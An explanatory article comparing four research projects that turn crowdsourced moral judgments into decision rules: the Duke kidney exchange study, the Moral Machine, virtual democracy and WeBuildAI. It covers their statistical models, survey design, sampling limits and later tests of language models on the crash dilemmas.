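# Crowdsourced moral judgment compared: the Duke kidney exchange study, the Moral Machine, virtual democracy and WeBuildAI

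## Why researchers turned to public moral judgments, and how the projects measure them

Crowdsourced moral judgment means asking many people to settle moral dilemmas and turning their answers into a rule that a computer can apply. Between 2016 and 2019, several overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at American universities, tried it on three kinds of decision: who should get a donated kidney, whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and which organisation should get a load of surplus food.

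In all of these decisions, software favours some people over others, sometimes without anyone intending it. In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is medically incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Computers work out the swaps because there are too many possible combinations for people to search. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients, only two of whom can get a transplant. Two of the three share a blood type and compete for one place. The standard software picks between them according to incidental details of how it was programmed to search for solutions.

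A programmer looking for a better justification might turn to moral philosophy. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016), written by a team from psychology, philosophy and computer science, reviews the main theories. Deontology treats morality as a system of rights and duties, which are fairly easy to write down but can be rigid. Consequentialism seeks the best total outcome, but the calculation can be enormous and its result can be wrong. Virtue ethics relies on good character, which takes long training and is hard to inspect. All three share a practical problem. "Don't kill" does not list the movements a machine must avoid, so the machine would first have to recognise which movements amount to killing in a given situation.

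Even if researchers could translate a moral theory perfectly into code, they would still have to choose which theory to use. Ethicists support many different theories, and Freedman and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify insisting on any one of them.

### The proposal to let models of people vote

Greene and colleagues suggested looking for tools in social choice, the theory of how a group can reach one decision from its members' differing preferences. Computational social choice is the branch that studies algorithms for doing this. They thought election methods would need to be adapted. An election usually has many voters and a few candidates, and the theory ignores the candidates' features. A machine may have to choose among a huge number of options, each defined by several features, using the preferences of only a few voters. They also doubted that counting preferences would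 be enough, since the result might break an ethical principle or a safety rule. They proposed replacing plain aggregation with a "fusion" of preferences, values and ethical principles, in which some principles act as fixed limits.

A year later, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) at Duke University proposed the version that the later projects took up. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* suggested describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collecting human judgments about them, and training a program to predict those judgments. To handle disagreement between people, the researchers suggested that a program could model each person's moral values separately and hold a vote among the models, or else rely on whatever values everyone shared. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded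 both teams, and recommended $275,000 for Rossi's project, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*. The idea has since spread well beyond single dilemmas. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want social choice to guide the whole development of AI systems, from data collection onwards.

Conitzer and colleagues also addressed the worry that a machine trained on human judgments could never be morally better than humans. They argued that people make idiosyncratic mistakes, which may cancel out when many views are combined. Averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove a bias that most respondents share. The same paper notes that the wording of a dilemma, or the order in which dilemmas appear, can shift people's answers in a consistent way. A system that aims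 to predict human judgment would have to reproduce such effects, while one that aims at coherent judgment would have to avoid them.

### The four projects

**The Duke kidney exchange study** began as Freedman's (2017) undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, which Conitzer supervised. Between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say which of two patients should receive a kidney. The team wanted to decide how to break ties between sets of swaps that produce the same number of transplants, and it tested its answer in simulation.

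**The Moral Machine** is a website that a group at the MIT Media Lab opened to the public in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone and choose which of two groups it should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed the answers in the paper *The Moral Machine experiment*.

**Virtual democracy** is a method for deciding a case by predicting how each person would rank the options and applying a voting rule to the predictions. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT developed the approach in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) and tried it on the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas. The name appears in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which calls the learned models that make these predictions "virtual voters" because they stand in for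 people when there is no time to consult them.

**WeBuildAI** (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied the method in Pittsburgh, where volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. Over a year, the project had the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build the rule that recommends where each donation should go.

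Several researchers worked on more than one of these projects. Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan of MIT worked on both the Moral Machine and the voting paper, which reuses the Moral Machine's data. Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon worked on both the voting paper and WeBuildAI. Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote the 2017 proposal and went on to work on the kidney study. The four projects are therefore closer to one research programme than to four independent tests, and a method used in several of them has not been independently tested each time.

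The projects had different reasons for asking the public, and those reasons affect whom they needed to ask. Noothigattu and colleagues use public opinion because nobody has a formal statement of the true ethical principles, so they settle for an approximation that society can agree on. Awad and colleagues care more about acceptance. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, the work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to buy the cars. That is a reason to survey future customers and road users everywhere. Lee and colleagues appeal to legitimacy and local knowledge, since people who help make a policy have better reason to support it and know their own needs. For that purpose, a project has to ask the people the rule will affect, and a large sample of strangers would not be enough.

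### The steps they share

All four projects follow roughly the same steps. The researchers choose the attributes that may count, ask people to compare alternatives in pairs, fit a statistical model to the answers, combine people's judgments into one score or ranking, and act on the result.

An attribute is a described property of an option, such as a patient's age or the distance a volunteer would have to drive. Choosing which attributes to show respondents is already a moral decision, because an attribute they never see cannot directly affect the rule. Freedman and colleagues deliberately leave race out of their patient descriptions so that the model cannot learn to weigh it, although they concede that subtler bias may remain. It can be hard to decide which attributes to include. Conitzer and colleagues wonder, for instance, whether it matters that one of two possible kidney recipients has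 made a large donation to medical research.

A pairwise comparison shows two options, such as two patients or a food pantry and a shelter, and asks which should be chosen. The questions are easy to answer, and the answers are easy to analyze statistically. According to Lee and colleagues, working through many concrete cases can also help people discover what they think and bring their general principles and their verdicts on cases into line with each other, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The format doesn't record how strongly people feel, so someone who finds the choice obvious and someone who is indifferent can give the same answer.

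Researchers fit a model to these choices to get numbers that also apply to comparisons nobody made. The projects differ in how they combine people's judgments. The kidney study pools everyone's answers and fits one model to them. The voting paper and WeBuildAI fit a separate model to each person's answers, then combine the models.

The last step is to use the outcome to break a tie between patients, steer a car, or give the charity's dispatcher a ranked list of recipients. The Moral Machine survey stops before this step. Awad and colleagues measure how much each attribute sways respondents, and they say that the public's ethical preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. The voting paper turned the same website's answers into a procedure for making decisions.

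### From choices to scores

Most of the models in these projects are random utility models. They assume that each option has a value to the person choosing, that this value varies randomly around an average, and that the person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. The random variation accounts for people sometimes choosing an option they value less on average.

The kidney study uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians often explain as a contest between players. Each option i has a positive score p_i, and the probability that i beats j is

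P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time, while an option with three times the other's score wins three-quarters of the time. Only the ratios matter, and doubling every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers can set one score to 1.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers for each pair. Respondents choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. With a's score set to 1.00, the 63 wins taken alone would put b at 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59, and the 72 wins would put c at 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. But those two scores imply that b beats c about 60 times in 100, and the respondents chose b only 58 times. There are three observed frequencies and only two scores left to adjust, so something has to give. The fitted model compromises on 1.00 for a,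 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c:

| Comparison | Observed share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.63 | 1.00 / 1.57 ≈ 0.64 |
| a over c | 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 |
| b over c | 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59 |

The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, and a nearly unanimous preference can be a mild one. Freedman and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as the worth of each patient, which would make a two and a half times as important as c. Pooling the responses also makes ethical disagreement indistinguishable from uncertainty. The 63 choices of a over b could come from 63 people who would always choose a and 37 who would always choose b, or from 100 people who are all unsure.

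Separate scores work when the options are few enough to list. A car could meet any number of different crashes, so the voting paper calculates an option's value from its attributes instead. Its Thurstone-Mosteller model is a random utility model with normally distributed values, that is, values that follow the familiar bell curve. Write x for the list of an option's attributes as numbers, and β for the list of weights that one voter gives to those attributes. The option's average value is the weighted sum β·x, and its value on any occasion is

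U_x ~ N(β·x, ½),

a normal distribution with mean β·x and variance ½. When the voter compares x with another option z, what matters is the difference between the two values. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference has variance 1, and the probability of choosing x is

P(x beats z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Suppose, to invent a case, that each additional person saved adds 0.5 to an option's value for some voter. An option that saves three people then leads one that saves a single person by 1.0, and Φ(1.0) is about 0.84. The model expects the voter to choose it 84 times in 100. With a lead of 0.5 the figure falls to 69, and with no lead at all it is 50.

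Noothigattu and colleagues look for the weights, β, that make a voter's answers as probable as possible. The function they maximise has a single peak, so a computer can find the best weights quickly even for a very large number of voters. WeBuildAI learns a vector of weights for each participant in much the same way.

The random utility model yields the Bradley-Terry formula if the chance variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Each option's score is then an exponential function of its average value. The weighted sum is a stronger assumption than the choice of curve. It gives an attribute the same weight whatever the other attributes are, so it cannot represent a voter who cares about driving distance only when the donation is small, unless the researchers add an attribute for that combination. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the simple form because it makes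 learning tractable, and they say that a richer one would need new methods.

### From rankings to a decision

Once each person has a model, the computer can rank any set of options by their average value for that person and treat the ranking as a ballot. A voting rule then combines the ballots. WeBuildAI uses the Borda count, in which a voter who ranks m options gives m − k points to the option in k-th place. With three options, the top place gets two points, the middle one and the bottom none. An option's score is the sum of its points from all voters.

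Lee and colleagues explain it with two voters and three possible recipients of a donation. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c, and voter 2 ranks them b, c, a.

| | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final order is b, a, c. If the voters had named only their favourites, a and b would have tied with one vote each, and they would also have tied in a head-to-head vote. The Borda count ranks b higher because voter 1 puts b second, while voter 2 puts a last.

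## The Moral Machine, an open online survey about unavoidable crashes

Each dilemma on the Moral Machine website appeared as two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group of characters, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of the pictures. Skull icons marked the characters who would die, and a button opened a written description that identified the characters.

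The dilemmas came in sessions of 13. Visitors could play as many sessions as they liked or leave halfway through one. At the end of a session, the site showed them which character they had spared most often and how their priorities compared with other visitors', and let them share these results on social media. It also offered an optional questionnaire about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Between June 2016 and December 2017, Awad and colleagues gathered 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

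### How the site built its dilemmas

The researchers chose nine attributes. Six of them were the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Every session had two dilemmas about each of these six, plus one with randomly chosen characters. The software chose from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, and put between one and five on each side of a dilemma.

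In an age dilemma, each character faced an older or younger counterpart of the same sex, such as a girl opposite an elderly woman. In a dilemma about the characters' sex, a female athlete might face a male one. To test the effect of group size, the software placed identical groups on both sides and then added characters to one.

The other three attributes describe the situation, and the software varied them at random in all of these dilemmas. They are which group dies if the car does nothing (two versions), whether the car's passengers are at risk or only pedestrians (three), and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally (three). Each arrangement of characters therefore yields 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 dilemmas. Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 arrangements in their supplementary information, which makes 25,594,686 dilemmas. No ordinary survey could recruit enough people to cover so many combinations,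 so the team built a website that people would visit for fun.

The survey's scenarios assume that the car always knows who everyone is and who will die, which the researchers concede is technologically unrealistic. Visitors also had to choose between two outcomes. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) repeat the objection that nobody could ask the car to disregard personal characteristics. Since the survey, several teams have run experiments that allow this answer.

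### How to read an average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes at once and researchers estimate from those choices how much each attribute matters. Political scientists use it to learn, for example, how a candidate's age or education affects voters. The Moral Machine varies the attributes at random, so differences other than age between younger and older groups tend to even out over many dilemmas.

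The result for each attribute is an average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when that attribute changes, taken over all the others. On the Moral Machine, choosing a group means sparing it. For age,

AMCE = P(spared | younger) − P(spared | older).

To compute this, the researchers turn each dilemma into two rows of data, one for each group. A row gets a 1 if the respondent spared that group and a 0 otherwise. The AMCE is the average for the younger groups minus the average for the older ones. Suppose respondents face 1,000 age dilemmas and spare the younger group in 745. The older group is spared in the other 255, so the AMCE is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the figure the study reports for age.

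The AMCE of 0.49 is a gap between two probabilities, not the share of people who think cars should favour the young, and very different populations could produce it. Everyone might spare the younger group about three times in four. About three-quarters of people might always spare the young while the rest always spare the old. Or 49% might always spare the young while everyone else chooses at random. None of these people would have endorsed a general rule about age.

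Passengers cannot jaywalk, so the team compared passengers with pedestrians only where there was no crossing signal, and compared legal with illegal crossing only between two groups of pedestrians. The team also checked whether answers depended on a dilemma's place in the session or on which side of the screen a group appeared. Any differences were small and did not change the direction of the effects.

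The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the researchers set against each other. Late in the project, the team added a few dilemmas between groups of the same type, such as young against young, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these pairs an equal share of the data would halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status. For example, when two young groups face each other, one survives whichever the respondent chooses, so young groups survive half the time. If these dilemmas made up half of young groups' appearances, their overall survival rate would fall from 0.745 to about 0.62. With the same change for older groups, their rate would rise from 0.255 to about 0.38, and the gap would shrink from 0.49 to about 0.245. The effect of number would stay the same, because a larger group can only face a smaller one. The differences in effect size between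 attributes, and possibly their ranking, therefore partly reflect the survey's design.

### What the respondents preferred

With the pairs that the team did use, the preferences run in this order, from strongest to weakest:

| Attribute | Respondents tended to spare | Rather than |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | pets |
| Number | more characters | fewer characters |
| Age | younger characters | older characters |
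| Law | pedestrians crossing legally | pedestrians crossing illegally |
| Social status | executives | homeless people |
| Fitness | fit characters | large characters |
| Sex | female characters | male characters |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians | passengers |
| Intervention | those who survive if the car stays on course | those who survive if it swerves |

Awad and colleagues single out the top three as possible building blocks for machine ethics. They describe the effects of status, fitness and sex as weaker but clear. Staying on course has an AMCE of only 0.06. In the accepted manuscript, they added that the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course seemed too weak to matter much in policy debates, but they left this out of the published article.

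The team also compared individual characters, using only the dilemmas with random characters. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were spared most often. The probability of sparing a lone girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing a lone adult. This gap is much smaller than the 0.49 found in the age dilemmas, partly because those set younger characters directly against older ones, while the other side of a random dilemma could hold anyone. Respondents spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog, despite the overall preference for humans over pets.

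### Differences between people and between countries

The researchers could study personal traits only among the 492,921 people whose questionnaires they analysed. They estimated how age, gender, education, income, politics and religion related to each of the nine preferences, and every effect was below 0.1. Women were somewhat keener than men to spare female characters, and more religious people were somewhat keener to spare humans. No trait reversed a preference. For example, women and men both favoured female characters, and older and younger people both favoured the young. Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't need to worry much about these differences. That is reasonable for the strong preferences but less so for the weakest ones, because the 0.1 limit is larger than the whole effect of staying on course.

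Countries differed more. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated nine AMCEs for each, and used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
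- **Southern:** Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also cared less than others about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women and fit people. The preferences for pedestrians and for lawful behaviour were about equally strong in all three clusters. These comparisons use standardised scores, which measure how far a country lies above or below the average country. People in a country with a low score for sparing the young may still favour the young, but less strongly than people elsewhere.

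The clusters also appeared among visitors who never opened the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them. But some of the country samples are small. A session contains only two age dilemmas, so 101 respondents from one country who each played once would give about 200 answers on age.

Awad and colleagues also compared the results with existing data about each country. Across 72 countries, people in those culturally closer to the United States gave answers more like those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. The researchers suggest explanations, such as everyday experience of inequality, but do not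 claim to have found the causes.

### The German rules and the advice to policymakers

In 2017, an ethics commission of Germany's federal transport ministry proposed rules for automated driving, which *How does the method change what we measure?* describes as a first step towards a legal framework for such cars. Awad and colleagues compare two of the rules with their findings.

Rule 7 of the German ethics commission on automated driving gives human life priority over animal life when a crash is unavoidable, and the respondents agreed. Rule 9 leaves open whether engineers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. The survey suggests that the public would strongly support such programming. But rule 9 also forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age. This conflicts with the respondents' preference for sparing the young, the third strongest in the data, and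 with their preferences about sex, fitness and status.

The researchers say that a government which refuses to give children special status must explain why and prepare for a "strong backlash" when a self-driving car sacrifices a child, but they do not tell policymakers to side with the public. The survey gives only indirect support for that forecast, because participants chose which group to spare and were never asked how they would react to a car that ignored age. The researchers are more cautious about the future in the accepted manuscript, where they note that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed real, identifiable people, and hope that governments will organise inclusive public consultations.

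### Who answered

The respondents were volunteers who came across the survey's website. About 70% of those who gave their gender were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive evidence of what society wants. They also argue that these volunteers resemble the tech-savvy people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. The results may therefore help a company learn what its first customers think, but they may not represent the views of pedestrians, who share the risk without buying a car.

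The team tested how much the unusual sample affected the results for the United States. They divided the American respondents who had completed the questionnaire into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and compared the size of each group with census data. They then gave more weight to people from under-represented groups and less weight to the rest. Twenty groups had no respondents, but these made up less than 4% of the census sample. The reweighting barely changed the strongest effects, and it left the direction and order of all nine the same, apart from the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

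This check is useful, but it assumes that people who play the Moral Machine think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who have never heard of it. If people who are curious about self-driving cars tend to hold particular moral views, reweighting by age and gender will not remove the bias. The team also did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries.

Another problem with the global averages is that they depend on how many people visited from each country. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France had especially high numbers of visitors. Weighting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting by population would give China and India the most influence. Awad and colleagues consider all three approaches defensible but open to criticism.

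The researchers are somewhat reassured by the correlations with other national data, which suggest that the differences between countries are more than noise. The correlations are weaker evidence of how strong a preference is within any one country. If the site attracted young, educated men everywhere, its data could still rank countries correctly while misrepresenting all of their populations in the same way.

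### Surveys of other samples

A Swedish survey largely avoids the problem of volunteers. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, used a University of Gothenburg panel and a sample matched to the Swedish population by sex, age and education. In spring 2017, while the Moral Machine was still collecting answers, 1,317 people made 12,815 choices. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either continue, killing its passengers, or swerve, killing the pedestrians on a crossing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions and varied the number of people in each group from one to five.

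When everyone involved was a blameless adult, respondents spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices. The figure fell to 61% when the pedestrians were crossing on a red light and rose to 89% when they were children. The respondents, a representative sample, therefore showed two of the main tendencies found in the Moral Machine, favouring the young and sparing jaywalkers less often.

The preference for pedestrians is much harder to reconcile with the Moral Machine, where it was the second weakest of the nine. The Swedish design may explain some of the difference. Pedestrians died only if the car swerved, so a respondent who disliked swerving would also appear to favour pedestrians. The Moral Machine separated these two motives by varying which group stood in the car's path, and both were weak. Respondents in the Swedish survey were also told to judge as impartial spectators, and the setting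 was different. The two studies don't show which of these differences matters most.

When the groups differed in size, the Swedish respondents saved the larger one in about two-thirds of choices, and only 20% of respondents did so every time. With blameless adults, the average respondent would sacrifice a single pedestrian only if the car held about four or more passengers, a threshold that a single average for "more lives" cannot show. Habla and colleagues liken this pattern to threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule holds until breaking it would save enough people.

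The conditions of a survey can change the answers, even with the same people and pictures. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, 2019) adapted the Moral Machine's pictures for seven studies in the United States and Denmark. In the first, 807 Americans chose between saving one passenger and one pedestrian. Those with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those with 30 seconds. People who imagined themselves as the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian.

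Frank and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly in the five-second group or too quickly in the 30-second group. The remaining groups may therefore differ in temperament as well as in the time they had, so time pressure may not explain all of the difference in their answers. Still, three further studies found effects in the same direction. The Moral Machine let visitors answer at any speed, so its averages mix quick reactions with considered judgments.

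### What researchers have done with the data since

Awad and colleagues made their data public, and other researchers have used it for purposes beyond describing opinion. Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system on 18,254,285 of the comparisons. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* draws up a moral profile for each of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas. It does this by counting how often each person's choices followed or broke the principles of various ethical theories. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter, with its own weights for 24 moral features, and simulates which policies the countries would approve.

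*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses country scores from the Moral Machine's website as a standard for judging robots that run on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The robots face serious but non-fatal dilemmas, so the audit relies on the assumption that preferences about deadly crashes also apply to these dilemmas. The scores place each country on a scale from the weakest preference among 117 countries to the strongest. On saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's preference was therefore the weakest, but its respondents were not necessarily indifferent to numbers.

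Researchers have also put the dilemmas to language models. *SimBench* (2025) tells a model to act as a user of the Moral Machine, as part of a test of how well models simulate human answers. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives models different personas and measures their preferences on the same nine attributes.

The broadest of these comparisons is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, who tested 75 model configurations from families including GPT, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Standard models answered 10,000 generated dilemmas each. Models that reason at length before answering took longer, so they answered 5,000. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for every model and measured their distance from the human results:

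D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ are those of the Moral Machine's respondents. A model with exactly the same average preferences as the respondents would have a distance of zero.

Larger models tended to be closer to the human results, but the distance shrank slowly, in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance was about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large, and halving it would take a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, though Takemoto relied on outside estimates of size for the commercial ones. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to the human results, especially small ones. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto allowed for size and model family, but 95% of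 the models dated from 2024 and 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

Tests like this can also miss part of how a model behaves, because an AMCE cannot represent a refusal to choose. Refusing may be a sensible response to a question about whether to kill a man or a woman. Takemoto's earlier study, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), excluded responses that did not clearly choose one of the two outcomes. In the experiments in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused at first because of their built-in safety mechanisms.

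Takemoto calls a smaller distance from the human results better alignment with human preferences, but notes that those results come mostly from people in Western countries. The results are also averages of volunteers' answers, which favored executives over homeless people and fit people over large ones. A model that gave no weight to status or fitness, as German rule 9 would require of a car, would be further from the human results than an otherwise identical model that copied those preferences.

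## The Duke kidney exchange study, a paid survey tested in simulation

The Duke team surveyed 389 people, far fewer than the Moral Machine reached, but used their answers at every step, from choosing the attributes to changing the software that matches patients with donors. Freedman and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

### How a kidney exchange finds its swaps

Incompatible blood types are a common reason a willing donor's kidney does not suit a patient. A patient can receive a kidney from a donor of the same blood type or of type O, and a patient of type AB can receive one from a donor of any type.

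Researchers draw an exchange's pool of patient-donor pairs as a network, with a point for each pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a cycle, in which each patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. The operations in a cycle all have to happen at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney could back out. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Many also use chains, which start with an altruistic donor who has no patient of their own. That donor gives to a patient in the pool, whose paired donor gives to the next patient, and so on.

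No donor can give more than one kidney, so no pair may appear in two cycles or chains at once. The software finds the best set that respects this rule by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

maximise Σ w_c·x_c, summed over all possible cycles and chains c,

subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 for every pair v, summed over the cycles and chains that contain v.

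Here x_c is 1 if the exchange goes ahead with c and 0 if not, and w_c is the total weight of the transplants in c. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solution gives the largest number of transplants the pool allows. Once cycles can include three or more pairs, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

Most working exchanges give some transplants more weight than others. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee often sets these weights ad hoc, and outsiders can rarely see how. In the United States, the weights depended on many factors, including which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had once donated an organ. The software therefore prioritized some patients over others long before anyone surveyed the public. The Duke study instead starts from equal weights, so respondents' views can matter only when two solutions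 tie.

The earlier example of three patients and two transplants shows how a tie arises. In pairs 1 and 3, the patient has blood type B and the donor has type A. In pair 2, the patient has type A and the donor has type B. Pair 2 can swap with either pair 1 or pair 3, and each swap gives two transplants. Three transplants are impossible because patients 1 and 3 both need the kidney from pair 2's donor. Patient 2 gets a kidney either way, so the tie is between patients 1 and 3.

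### How respondents chose the attributes

To find grounds for preferring one patient to another, the team asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. For $0.85, each respondent named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded anything the matching software already considered, such as medical compatibility, and any category that did not have more mentions in favour than against. Eight remained:

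| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future, such as life expectancy | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude to the surgery and recovery | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three attributes, since support fell sharply after the third, general health. This gave the public a say in which attributes to use, a choice the Moral Machine's researchers had made themselves.

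The figure for age is probably too high. The instructions gave age as an example of an attribute that a policy might consider, and the researchers admit that this likely pushed people towards naming it. They had chosen it because people often named it in informal trials of the survey and because American kidney policy already used age to some extent. Age led by enough that it might have made the top three without the example, but these data don't show how many of the 80 would have named it unprompted.

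An open question also records what comes to mind, which differs from what people would accept if asked directly. Criminal record got only nine mentions in favour. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 respondents might have said yes to a direct question about it, but few would think of crime while reading about health policy. The same could apply to dependents or to attributes that nobody mentioned.

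Another gap is that respondents read about a waiting list, but the study applied their answers to an exchange. Patients on a waiting list hope for a kidney from a stranger, usually one who has died. Patients in an exchange each bring a living donor whose kidney goes to somebody else. People might think this difference changes who deserves priority, but neither Duke survey included that question.

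### Scores for eight patients

For the second survey, the team reduced each category to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine to make eight possible patients, and so 28 different pairs.

A new group of 289 people, each paid $1.00, judged all 28 pairs in random order, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. They imagined having one kidney to give. Half saw the two patients in each pair in reversed positions on the screen, so that a habit of clicking the upper one would not distort the totals. One question, which Freedman and colleagues reproduced on a conference poster, was a choice between a 70-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer.

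The team fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the answers and set the top patient's score to 1:

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | no major problem | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | no major problem | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | no major problem | 56.1% | 0.070 |
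| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | no major problem | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

When only one attribute of the top patient is changed, past skin cancer lowers the score to 0.236, heavy drinking to 0.103, and being 70 to 0.070. Age has the largest effect, but the model can still favor an older patient. In the question from the poster, it gives the older patient a chance of 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), or about 66%, of being chosen.

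These penalties apply only to the particular values tested in the survey. A 50-year-old patient would presumably be penalized less than a 70-year-old, and Freedman and colleagues warn that the penalty for drinking might not exceed the penalty for active cancer. Respondents may also infer things that the descriptions don't state. Someone who picks the 30-year-old may care about age itself or may expect a young patient to benefit from the kidney for more years. These two motives would lead to different policies for a 70-year-old in excellent health.

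The researchers expected people to see the top patient as at least as good as every rival on all three attributes, yet that patient lost 6% of the time. Some respondents may have favoured the person who seemed worse off. Others may have been careless, as the fastest finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per comparison. Respondents could not say that they were unsure or that the two patients had an equal claim. The Duke group took up this limitation in later work, along with the question of whether people give the same answer twice.

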